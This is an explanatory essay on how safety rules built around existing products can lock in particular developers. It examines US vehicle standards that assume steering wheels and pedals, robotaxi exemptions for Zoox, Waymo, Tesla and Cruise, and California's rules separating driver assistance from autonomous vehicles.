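# How safety rules written for one development path can lock in particular AI developers

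## How a safety rule can favour one way of building a system

Governments write safety rules to keep products from injuring users and bystanders. The drafters have to describe the product a rule covers, and they usually base the description on products already on sale. This is reasonable, since they cannot inspect products that do not exist yet. But a developer who builds a different kind of product for the same purpose may find that the rule forbids it, makes it more expensive to sell, or does not cover it at all.

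In cars, medical devices and artificial intelligence (AI), a development path is one way of building and releasing a system. A car company, for instance, can remove the driver from the start or improve driver assistance step by step until the driver has little left to do. Lock-in is a lasting advantage that a rule gives one path or firm and that differences in safety do not explain. Many rules burden one product more than another because it is more dangerous, and that is not lock-in.

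### Why rules copy the product in front of them

A rule must define what it covers so that inspectors and courts can tell which products it binds. Drafters can define a thing by what it does or by what it looks like. In 2002 the European Union defined communications networks by function, roughly as systems that convey signals, whatever information the signals carry. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (whose members include Amazon and Microsoft), point out that this wording has since accommodated many new technologies. Definitions by appearance are easier to write and apply, but their assumptions can go unnoticed for decades. Drafters of traffic law, for example, had no reason to ask whether a car would have a driver, and full automation "eliminates an historical constant: human drivers" (Carp, 2018, *Autonomous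 Vehicles*).

A rule also needs something to measure. Regulators care about harm, but it often comes too late or too rarely to serve as the test. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a summary of a Harvard workshop of regulators and researchers, contrasts a smokestack, where a monitor can read the emissions continuously, with a nuclear accident, which an agency can only try to predict. Where regulators can't measure directly, the rule has to rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk.

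A proxy for safety works because it correlates with safety among the products the regulator has seen. Among solid timber doors, for example, a thicker door generally holds back a fire for longer, so a regulator can judge fire safety by measuring thickness. Once someone offers a thin steel door with a fireproof core, thickness is no longer a reliable guide to fire resistance.

### Design standards and performance standards

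A design standard prescribes the parts or methods of a product. For example, a building code might require every bedroom door to be solid timber at least 45 millimetres thick. A performance standard might instead require the door to hold back a test fire for thirty minutes and let the maker decide how. Under the timber rule, a company that makes steel doors could not sell them for bedrooms, however well they resisted fire.

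Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, argue that design standards age quickly because they fix a regulator's choice of technology, and that they lock in some technologies at the expense of competing ones. US policy has long favoured performance standards instead. President Clinton ordered agencies in 1993 to specify performance wherever feasible, President Bush kept the order, and President Obama repeated the preference in 2011. Coglianese and colleagues trace the idea of performance standards to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make the walls of a house solid and a ship tight.

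In practice, performance standards and prescriptive standards differ by degree. A railway rule can require that trackside plants not become a fire hazard, or that they stay at least three feet from the track. An aviation rule can aim to prevent injuries in crashes, or it can require engines powerful enough to reach cruising altitude quickly. Narrower requirements allow fewer designs, and regulators sometimes write a performance specification that only one design could meet. An agency may also accept proof of performance only from a simulation method it has approved, which makes the rule largely prescriptive again. Judging how many development paths a standard leaves open therefore means checking which products could actually pass, because the standard's label is a poor guide.

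Performance standards have drawbacks too. Small firms without the engineers to search for a compliant design may prefer to be told exactly what to install. Maxwell and Bourreau think performance standards may be the wrong choice where compliance is hard to verify and failure would be grave, as at a nuclear power plant. Firms can also learn to pass the test without fully achieving its purpose, as The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) describes.

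### Four steps from proxy to lock-in

The process begins when a regulator chooses a proxy for safety while one way of building a system dominates, and it does not require anyone to act in bad faith. If every door in the country is timber, for example, the manufacturers who answer the regulator's consultation make timber doors, the fire laboratory has tested timber doors, and thickness looks like the obvious thing to measure.

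When a product from another path arrives, the rule may ban it, though the maker may be able to get an exemption, usually by proving that the product is equally safe. The rule may instead allow the product but raise the maker's costs by requiring extra tests or parts that serve no purpose in the new design. Or it may not cover the product, which frees the maker from duties that its rivals bear but can also leave it without a clear legal route to market.

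Existing and proposed rules can favour some ways of building a system over others. US vehicle standards that assume a steering wheel and pedals hinder cars built without them, and rules that require a driver to be present hinder driverless cars. A New Jersey bill, S1677, specifies sensors for self-driving cars. US regulators clear many medical devices by comparing them with an earlier device, which favours new devices that resemble existing ones. Medical AI that changes after approval fits poorly into a system of one-time review. Some AI laws attach duties to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so they can miss capable models trained with less. Other measures for identifying the most advanced AI would also each favour some development methods over others.

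A safety rule can steer investment towards the development path where compliance costs less. Suppose a firm can build a product by path A, which would be worth $100 million to it before compliance costs, or by path B, which would be worth $140 million. If compliance cost $10 million on either path, the firm would choose B, which would leave it $130 million rather than $90 million. But suppose the rule was drafted with A in mind, so compliance costs $10 million on A and $60 million on B. The firm would then choose A, which would leave it $90 million rather than $80 million.

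Any difference in compliance cost above $40 million would have had the same result. Because nobody builds B, nobody pays the $60 million, so an official who adds up what industry spends on the rule will find $10 million a product and may well conclude that the rule is cheap.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on risk. Suppose B would do more harm to other people than A does if B faced only $10 million of requirements. If the extra harm comes to less than $40 million, society loses by going without B. If it comes to more, A is the better choice and the rule has steered the firm correctly.

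The last step is political, as firms on the favoured path defend the rule when it comes up for revision. They have paid to comply, trained staff and equipped factories around it, so a change would waste that spending and let rivals in. As incumbents, they also have the data and lawyers to take part. The firm that would have built B may not exist to argue for a change.

### How an early lead lasts

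*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. Its example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. The machine's typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so he rearranged the letters to make this happen less often. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 such machines in the United States, and there were rival designs without typebars.

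Then teachers of touch typing built their method around the Remington keyboard. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, so offices kept buying it. Retraining typists became more expensive while changing the keys on a machine became cheap, so manufacturers switched to the layout typists knew. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was the standard, while better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

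In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) dispute the lesson David drew from QWERTY. They reviewed records of typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. David had relied partly on US Navy tests from the 1940s, and he conceded that a single story could not show how much of the world works this way. Similarly, if a safety rule favours one development path and that path survives, this does not prove that the excluded path was better.

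Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some have a natural preference for A and others for B, but each technology also pays better the more people have already chosen it, since use brings improvement. Take an adopter who prefers B. Let *a* and *b* be the starting payoffs of A and B to this adopter, *s* the gain from each earlier adoption, and *m* and *n* the numbers who have already chosen A and B. The adopter will pick A anyway if

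*a* + *sm* > *b* + *sn*, which is the same as *m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

Once A's lead passes that point, adopters of both types choose A, and B never recovers.

The firm in the earlier example fits this model. Suppose A starts at $100 million, B starts at $140 million, and each earlier product on a path adds $5 million to the payoff of the next. With no rule, A needs a lead of more than eight products before developers who prefer B choose A instead. The rule costs $10 million on path A and $60 million on path B, so the starting payoffs become $90 million and $80 million. The critical lead falls from eight to minus two, and every developer chooses A from the start. After nine products, A's payoff before compliance costs has risen to $145 million, while B's is still $140 million. If the government repeals the rule at that point, developers go on choosing A. A subsidy could still move them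 to B, but it would have to exceed $5 million after nine products and $60 million after twenty. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded more generally that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift an economy off such a path.

### Capture and accident

Nobody planned QWERTY's lead, but some rules favour one side because somebody wanted them to. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, a phrase he did not use. In his account, firms want to use the state's power to coerce against their competitors. They often prefer this to cash, since newcomers could claim a share of a subsidy, whereas a barrier keeps them out. The few firms that gain have enough at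 stake to follow the matter closely, while each member of the public loses too little to bother. Stigler noted that the US airline regulator had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that building unions had used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials.

Stigler's main statistical evidence concerned trucks. By the early 1930s every US state limited their size and weight. Stigler found looser limits in states where the average railway haul was longer, because trucks competed less with trains there. An extra 100 miles of haul went with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay a good objection. Thinly populated states have long hauls, but they also have fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety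 might have set the same limits. They add that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a few years of the article, and that industries often fight costly rules and lose. Regulatory capture does happen, but Stigler went too far in claiming that it happens "as a rule".

Rules can also favour one technology without any lobbying. Since 2009, European radio licences have been supposed to leave operators free to choose their technology. But Maxwell and Bourreau observe that the engineers who divide the spectrum have particular technologies in mind. The size of the blocks and of the gaps between them largely determines which technologies an operator can use.

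Intended capture and accidental bias can put the same burden on an outsider, but capture is harder to undo. An agency can correct an honest mistake once somebody points it out, whereas a captured agency has reasons to leave the rule alone. Accidental bias can also become capture over time, because firms that did nothing to obtain a rule will still lobby to keep it.

### What "technology neutrality" means

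The usual answer to this problem is that rules should be technology-neutral. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined this as one of the one-liners of technology policy, and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that its advocates use the term in "a number of divergent senses". Some mean that a standard should state a result and leave the method open, which is a performance standard. Others mean that the same legal principles should apply whatever the technology, or that regulators should not push a market towards the structure they prefer. Meyers and colleagues add that a neutral law can survive technical change without constant amendment.

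These aims can conflict. A law that covers every technology is durable, but Maxwell and Bourreau warn that it also tempts regulators to intervene in new markets before anything has gone wrong there. Europe's choice of GSM as the mobile phone standard in the 1990s was not neutral, but policymakers thought it essential to a common market in handsets. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) hold that nobody can tell whether a policy is neutral from its wording alone, without an economic analysis of its effects.

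Neutrality is not always worth having either. Meyers and colleagues, who favour it, accept that a rule may single out a technology when some technical feature is a reasonable proxy for risk. Specific rules can also be easier to administer and harder to game. But Meyers and colleagues would also extend the principle to how firms divide up the work. For example, office software can run on a worker's own machine or in the cloud, and a law that assumes one arrangement of suppliers and customers can favour one option without mentioning technology.

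### Three tests

With "neutral" so hard to pin down, it is more useful to put three narrower questions to each rule.

1. Does the burden differ between paths? The comparison takes in bans, compliance costs, delays and gaps in coverage, for products that do the same job.
2. Does a difference in risk explain it? A heavier burden on a more dangerous product is what a safety rule is for.
3. Does it persist after the technology changes? A regulator who rewrites the timber rule soon after the first steel door appears has delayed one manufacturer. If the rule still stands twenty years later, that is lock-in.

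None of the questions concerns motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. Two of the truck laws that Stigler cited illustrate the first two questions. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway. Road safety is a poor explanation for halving the limit, because a load does the same damage to a mile of road however many stations the truck serves. The burden on trucks also varied across the states, but the reason is harder to judge. Population density may account for some of the variation, and its effect cannot be separated from the influence of the railways using Stigler's figures.

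## Vehicle standards that assume a steering wheel and pedals

The US government issued its first national safety standards for new vehicles in 1967, when every car had a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now maintains these Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover many parts of a vehicle, including brakes, lights, mirrors, tyres and airbags. Some companies want to sell purpose-built vehicles, meaning ones without a steering wheel, pedals or other controls for a human driver. These companies face requirements that make sense only if a person is driving.

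### How a car becomes legal to sell

In the US, a manufacturer can sell a new car model without prior government approval, but it must certify that the vehicle meets every applicable standard and attach a label saying so. European authorities examine a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA checks cars afterwards by buying them and running the tests described in the standards. It also investigates defects and can order recalls. The law requires the standards to be objective, so that two laboratories testing the same car should reach the same result. The standards therefore describe equipment and test procedures in detail.

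Standard No. 135, on the brakes of cars and other light vehicles, combines a performance standard with a design standard. In its basic test, a car must stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 70 metres, using any braking technology. But the standard also requires a foot control for the service brakes (the ordinary brakes, not the parking brake), and the test procedure limits how hard the test driver may push the pedal. A car without a brake pedal therefore fails, even if its brakes are excellent.

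Standard No. 102 requires a display of the gear positions "in view of the driver". According to NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), the display is meant to keep drivers from choosing the wrong gear and accelerating by accident. Nobody in the car can make that mistake when software changes gear.

In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) said that the standards on lights, wipers and defrosters also assume a human driver with manual controls, refer to where that person sits, and call for someone to work the controls during tests. Standard No. 110 requires a placard with tyre information on the "driver's side", but the law firm Covington (2026) points out that a car without controls has no driver's side.

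None of this looks like regulatory capture, because no manufacturer was selling a driverless car in 1967 and so nobody stood to gain from keeping one off the market.

### Ten years of repairs

Google asked NHTSA in November 2015 how the standards would apply to a small car it was developing with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency's chief counsel replied in February 2016 that, where no occupant could drive the vehicle, NHTSA would treat the self-driving system as the "driver". Google would still have had to show that the software met requirements meant for a person, and the standards contained no tests for that. No reading of "driver" could satisfy the foot-control clause in No. 135, because a computer cannot operate a control by foot, so Google needed an exemption or a change to the rule.

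The changes took more than four years. NHTSA lists a request for comments in February 2018, a preliminary notice in May 2019, a proposal on protecting occupants in 2020 and a final rule on 30 March 2022. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, explained that the older text used terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel", which have no meaning in a vehicle without them. The final rule replaced or clarified these terms and kept the same level of crash protection. It also stopped applying the occupant standards to vehicles that carry no people, such as delivery robots.

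The 2022 rule is in force, but it covers only the standards that protect people in a crash. It did not change the standards meant to prevent crashes, including those on brakes and gear displays.

In 2026 NHTSA addressed these with four notices that cover five standards. On 16 March it proposed to drop the gear display (No. 102) and the defrosting and wiping requirements (Nos. 103 and 104) for automated vehicles without manual controls. On 1 April it proposed to move the tyre placard to the left side of such vehicles or to another place it approves. The brake-pedal notice followed on 26 June, with public comment open until 27 July. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* states only that the agency had "commenced rulemaking", though some outlets reported a finished rule. On 30 July, the Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved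 to operate without steering wheels* (2026) still described losing the brake pedal as something that "could be next".

The other 2026 notices were also still proposals when Covington reviewed them at the end of June. NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June, but these only deleted obsolete text on matters such as roof strength. Even those deletions took about a year from proposal to publication, so a final rule on pedals before 2027 would be quick.

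The brake proposal would let a vehicle that no human will ever drive omit the pedal, but the vehicle would still have to stop within the same distance, which NHTSA would measure with a different test procedure. A car that keeps its manual controls would still have to meet every existing requirement, even if software does all the driving.

In its gear-display notice, NHTSA said it could not estimate the savings because the market was too new to count the affected vehicles and because it believed manufacturers would rather request an exemption than install a useless display. As with path B in the earlier example, the burden hardly appears in the records.

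New rules can also reintroduce the assumption of a driver. In early 2025 NHTSA finished a rule that expanded seat-belt warnings. Companies asked it to adapt the visual warnings for automated vehicles with no driver's seat, but the agency refused in April 2026, saying the request was out of scope and needed more study.

### The exemption route

Until the standards change, a company can apply under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations for permission to sell vehicles that do not meet them.

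1. The manufacturer chooses a legal ground. The usual one for a robotaxi is that the vehicle is, overall, at least as safe as one that meets the standards. Others cover low-emission vehicles, new safety features and small manufacturers in financial hardship.
2. It files a petition that names each requirement the vehicle misses, gives evidence of equal safety, and argues that an exemption would be in the public interest.
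3. NHTSA publishes the petition and invites comments.
4. The agency grants or refuses the exemption and may attach conditions. On every ground except hardship, the manufacturer may sell or deploy at most 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months, for up to two years, and then has to apply for renewal.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has gone through all four steps. Its electric vehicle has no manual controls and two facing rows of seats. Zoox applied in September 2025 for relief from parts of eight standards, and more than a hundred comments arrived before the comment period closed on 10 April 2026. Covington reports that industry, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability organisations supported the application, while organised labour and some individuals criticised it.

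NHTSA approved the petition on 29 July, about ten months after Zoox filed it. Roy (2026) reports in *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* that Zoox may deploy 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years but may not sell any to the public. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and NHTSA will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behave.

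Zoox already had a more limited permission under NHTSA's separate exemption programme for demonstrations, which lets companies carry passengers but not charge them. NHTSA opened the programme to US-built vehicles in August 2025, and Zoox received the first such grant.

Ten months is fairly quick by past standards. Nuro, which made a small delivery robot, waited about sixteen months for the Part 555 exemption it received in February 2020. General Motors (GM) applied in February 2022 for the Origin, a driverless shuttle that its subsidiary Cruise was developing, and still had no answer in July 2024. A bill now before Congress, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026, would give NHTSA one year to decide such requests.

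The cap on the number of exempt vehicles may matter more than the wait for an exemption. Suppose designing a new vehicle and equipping a factory to build it costs $500 million. If the maker can build only 5,000 under an exemption, that comes to $100,000 per vehicle, not counting parts such as batteries and sensors. A rival that adds sensors to a mass-produced model shares its design and factory costs with the carmaker's ordinary customers. The exemption might be renewed or the rules might change, but the exempt firm has to commit the money before it knows whether either will happen.

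### Four robotaxi designs

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, avoids the problem by using ordinary cars. Alvarez (2026), in *NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles*, notes that its Jaguar I-PACE cars still have traditional controls. They can meet the standards like any other Jaguar, and Waymo needs no federal exemption to run them without a driver. Waymo is the successor to the Google project that wrote to NHTSA in 2015. It retired its small car without pedals in 2017 and moved to Chrysler minivans, saying that mass-produced vehicles would bring its technology to more people sooner. The brake standard alone does not explain this decision, since a technology company had good reasons not to become a car manufacturer.

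Zoox instead designed its whole vehicle around passengers, so it had to prove to NHTSA that the vehicle was as safe as one that meets the standards, and accept a limit on the size of its fleet.

Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals. According to Alvarez, production began in February 2026, and Tesla says the car meets the existing federal standards without an exemption. If Tesla is right, it can build as many as it likes. But the claim is hard to reconcile with a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes, and NHTSA would have had little reason to propose removing that requirement if a car without pedals already complied.

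US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla can claim compliance without prior approval, and NHTSA can dispute the claim later. Zoox also certified its robotaxi as compliant in 2022, and NHTSA began investigating that certification the next year. The agency closed the case in August 2025, when it gave Zoox the demonstration exemption and required it to remove or cover its statements of compliance. If the brake proposal becomes final, Tesla's difficulty with pedals will disappear for new cars. That would reward Tesla for building first, while Zoox waited ten months for permission under the same standards.

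Cruise's switch away from the Origin is the best evidence that the standards have affected a firm's choice of design. In July 2024 GM told its shareholders that Cruise would base its next robotaxi on the Chevrolet Bolt, a conventional car, instead of the Origin. GM said the switch addressed the regulatory uncertainty caused by the Origin's unusual design and that the Bolt would cost much less per vehicle. These reasons overlap, because a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year would have raised the cost of each Origin.

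GM was also cutting its spending on Cruise at the time. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The standards help explain why GM preferred the Bolt to the Origin, but not why it gave up on robotaxis five months later.

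### California's inspection list

State rules can contain the same assumption. The California Public Utilities Commission licenses companies that carry passengers for money, while the state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether an automated vehicle may use the roads. The commission's general order for charter carriers includes a 19-point vehicle inspection. Zoox's vehicle has no windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors, speedometer or mechanism for adjusting a front seat, so Zoox needed exemptions from the inspection rules to run its pilot service. Commission staff could grant these for 12 months and renew them once, but pilots often last longer than two years. After a company moved from a pilot to full deployment, the commissioners had to approve each exemption.

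CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on 4 September, would apply the inspection and record-keeping rules only to equipment that the vehicle has. A company would no longer need an exemption for a missing item that neither state nor federal law requires. According to the draft, nobody had contested the earlier exemptions and the commission had observed no safety problems from them.

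Under the proposal, companies using purpose-built vehicles would still have other duties. A company that adds any new type of vehicle, with or without a steering wheel, would have to update its plan for informing passengers and obtaining their consent. For a driverless service, it would also have to update its passenger safety plan.

It is unclear whether the commission adopted the equipment clause. The draft had no legal effect until a vote, which could take place on 8 October at the earliest. Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, reported on 8 December that the commissioners had voted 5–0 to let robotaxis serve airports, which the same draft covered, so they probably approved the equipment clause too. But Hale writes that the commission dropped its own approval step for airport rides, whereas the September draft kept a staff approval. The text seems to have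 changed before the vote, so the equipment clause may have changed as well.

### The case for keeping the controls at first

Most of the equipment in these disputes is useless without a driver, but a steering wheel can still be useful in a driverless car. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of robotaxis that became confused at the scenes of fires and crashes. A police officer or firefighter can drive a Waymo out of the way, but can't do that with a vehicle that has no controls. Lee expects this to matter less as the software improves, but he thought it reasonable to keep steering wheels for at least the first few years. New Jersey's S1677 also has a clause on manual controls.

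Andrew Miller, replying to Lee, accepted the safety benefit but argued that a steering-wheel requirement "locks in 'automated driving as a feature for personal vehicles'" as the default. Under that default, most people would keep owning cars, which would gradually become able to drive themselves. Miller thinks robotaxis built from conventional cars will not be attractive enough to change this, and that developers need to try other forms from the start, including delivery vehicles and automated transit.

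Miller's argument is weaker for taxis than for the other uses. Waymo has built a robotaxi business with ordinary cars, and a steering wheel in front barely affects a passenger in the back seat. But Lee conceded that a delivery vehicle could be much smaller and cheaper without space for a driver, and requiring that space would remove most of the reason to build one. He remained ambivalent, partly because he feared that regulators might replace the steering-wheel requirement with something worse.

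Vehicles without steering wheels could also let emergency crews move them. A regulator could require that a firefighter be able to move a stopped vehicle within a few minutes and let the manufacturer choose the method, such as a remote operator, a plug-in controller or a release that lets people push the vehicle. In 2026, NHTSA was planning to open dockets on remote assistance and on how automated vehicles deal with emergency responders. Those dockets would be a natural place for such a rule.

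### Applying the three tests

The burden differs between paths. Waymo and Zoox both carry passengers in cities without a driver, but only Zoox needs a federal exemption and has a cap on its fleet size. The burden also depends on how much legal risk a firm will accept, since Tesla has built a car without pedals and simply declared it compliant.

Risk explains only a little of this. NHTSA concluded that the gear display meets no safety need in a vehicle without controls, and the same is true of a driver's wipers. The case for a brake pedal is stronger because emergency crews may need to drive the vehicle away, but Standard No. 135 does not require the pedal for that purpose, and crews would need other controls as well.

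More important, the standards do not test whether a driverless car's software will brake when it should, which is the main new danger. NHTSA calls that a separate question, and Covington notes that the brake standard does not address it. Limiting the number of vehicles might be a sensible precaution while regulators learn how well the software drives, but the danger is the same in a Waymo as in a Zoox, so any such limit should apply to both.

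The foot-control clause was still in force ten years after NHTSA's reply to Google. The 2026 proposals would not remove every obstacle, since they cover five standards and Zoox needed relief from parts of eight. NHTSA says only that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once the updates are complete. By the definition used here, this is lock-in in favour of cars with manual controls.

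The size of the advantage is harder to judge. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reported in August 2026 that Waymo had extended its lead over the past year, and that Tesla's taxis still mostly ran with a safety rider in the front seat. The federal standards cannot be the main cause of Tesla's delay, because Tesla needs no exemption to remove the safety rider from a conventional car. Waymo has the more proven software, and outsiders cannot tell how far Zoox would have got without the wait and the cap.

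Waymo's lead does not tie it to conventional cars. In Arthur's model, each adoption makes the leading technology more attractive, but much of what Waymo learns from its Jaguars is about traffic, and it could use that knowledge in a vehicle without a steering wheel. So a change in the standards could still open the market to new vehicle designs, even if it came too late to help the firms that tried them first.

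NHTSA's changes to the standards may also favour whichever company is present while it makes them. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) noted that the Zoox exemption came with a promise that safety regulations would evolve "as Zoox's technology advances". Regulators have to learn from some company, and Zoox will have the only exempt commercial fleet. But the new brake test will need a way to trigger the brakes in a car without a pedal. If NHTSA specifies a method that suits Zoox's control system, the next company with an unusual vehicle may have to ask for an exemption from the new test.

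## Driver-presence rules and the line between assistance and self-driving

A conventional car meets the federal standards whether or not anybody is driving it. States mostly decide whether someone has to sit behind the wheel, and California regulates this in more detail than most. In the San Francisco area, Waymo sells rides in cars with an empty driver's seat, and two state agencies oversee its automated driving. Tesla's ride service in the same area is legally a chauffeur service, with a person in the driver's seat and Tesla's driving software switched on for at least part of nearly every trip.

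### Where California draws the line

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. California law depends mainly on the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 the software does the driving, and the person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 car can drive with nobody inside under stated conditions, such as within one city, and a Level 5 car could do so anywhere.

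California regulations define an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". The statute excludes cars with aids such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping if a human must still control or monitor them. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, which opened a review of the robotaxi rules in August 2025, a Level 2 car does not need an autonomous-vehicle permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and does not qualify for one. The commission's robotaxi permits require a DMV permit, so they do not cover Level 2 cars either.

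The definition of self-driving depends on whether a person has to pay attention, which a bystander cannot tell from how the car drives. Under SAE's scheme, a system's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do. If two cars with equally good software drive the same route with nobody touching the wheel, but only one maker tells its drivers to keep watching, the law puts the cars in different categories.

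At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Ariel Wolf testified to California lawmakers that there were "really just two technologies to focus on", autonomous vehicles and driver assistance. This division fits a taxi with nobody at the wheel and a family car with lane keeping, but Tesla's service is harder to place.

### Waymo's route to an empty seat

A company that wants to run a driverless service like Waymo's in California starts with the state's DMV, which adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for deployment, which means commercial use. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case,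 a structured argument, with evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

A well-funded firm can easily meet the mileage requirement. Ten cars that each cover 100 miles a day would finish the 50,000 miles for one phase in 50 days. Waymo already had permission to deploy when the DMV announced these minimums, so they will mostly affect companies that come after it.

To sell rides, the company also needs a charter-party carrier permit from the Public Utilities Commission, the licence for limousines and other prearranged hire cars. It then joins one of the commission's autonomous-vehicle programmes, which began with pilots in 2018. A 2020 decision set the terms for collecting fares. For driverless service, the company submits a plan for keeping passengers safe. The commission approved Waymo's driverless service in August 2023, and San Francisco challenged the approval in court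 and lost.

Expanding a service area requires further approvals. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the DMV had approved a large extension of Waymo's territory in 2025. Waymo applied to the California Public Utilities Commission on 28 January 2026, and the commission approved the extension six and a half months later, on 14 August (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026).

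Waymo must also send the commission quarterly data on its trips, including times, locations, miles and wheelchair access. It reports the date, place and type of each collision, any citations, and each "stoppage event", a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The DMV's new rules also require the company to report system failures and hard braking and to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. They let police cite the company for moving violations.

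### Tesla's route with a driver

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in California in July 2025 on a charter permit, which the state regulator confirmed to the trade press in March 2026 (EVXL, *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*, 2026). In January 2026, Tesla (2026) told the regulator that it lacked the permits to carry passengers autonomously in the state. Every ride had a safety driver in the driver's seat, using the Level 2 system that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

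By the end of October 2025, Tesla (2025) had completed more than 40,000 rides in California and reported three crashes involving these cars to NHTSA. It blamed none of them on the software. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist. In the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind as it slowed.

| | Autonomous vehicle (Level 3 and above) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
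|---|---|---|
| DMV autonomous-vehicle permit | Required | Not available |
| Minimum testing for a car | 50,000 miles in each phase | None |
| Safety case | Required | None |
| Permission to carry passengers | Charter permit and a place in an autonomous-vehicle programme | Charter or ride-hailing permit |
| Quarterly autonomous-vehicle data | Required for deployment | None |
| Service with an empty driver's seat | Possible after driverless testing | Not possible |

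Tesla still has to report serious crashes to NHTSA, including those that cause a death, set off an airbag or send someone to the hospital for treatment. But those reports do not show how many miles the software drove or how often a driver had to correct it.

The difference is clearest when both cars have a driver. The commission's "drivered" deployment programme covers autonomous cars that carry a safety driver, and companies in it must file the quarterly reports. Tesla does not have to file them, though a passenger in either car would see much the same thing, a person at the wheel who mostly watches.

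### The dispute before the commission

The commission asked in its 2025 order whether carriers that use Level 2 systems should train their drivers, ask passengers for consent or buy extra insurance. Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla and Waymo were on opposite sides, with Uber and Zoox also involved. The four companies whose views on Level 2 are on record, Tesla, Waymo, Uber and Lyft, accepted the legal definition and argued about which duties should apply on each side of it.

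Waymo wanted Level 2 carriers to file the same quarterly reports as autonomous cars with safety drivers, but it did not ask the commission to ban Level 2 from passenger service. Waymo (2026) also asked that these carriers get each rider's consent before a trip and stop calling the service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". It gave safety, transparency and rider education as its reasons. The proposals would also have made a competitor bear some of the same costs as Waymo and taken away that competitor's best marketing term.

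Uber wanted a clearer separation between driver assistance and full autonomy, with rules on how Level 2 carriers describe their cars, so that passengers would not mistake one for the other. Uber has a stake on both sides, because it dispatches human drivers and, in Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars.

Lyft argued that Level 2 cars on ride-hailing platforms should stay outside the autonomous-vehicle programmes because the state's vehicle code does not class them as autonomous. Staying outside means Lyft does not have to collect data on every driver who switches on lane keeping in a privately owned car. Tesla quoted Lyft's argument and strongly agreed with it, though a Lyft driver using lane keeping has a rather different job from a Tesla employee supervising a company car.

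Zoox has no Level 2 taxi business to protect. According to the CPUC's summary, its filings on other questions argued that autonomous carriers should be treated like ordinary ones. For example, Zoox argued that autonomous carriers should not have to file special notices to serve an airport, because charter and ride-hailing companies do not. Waymo, by contrast, wanted to raise the duties of Level 2 carriers.

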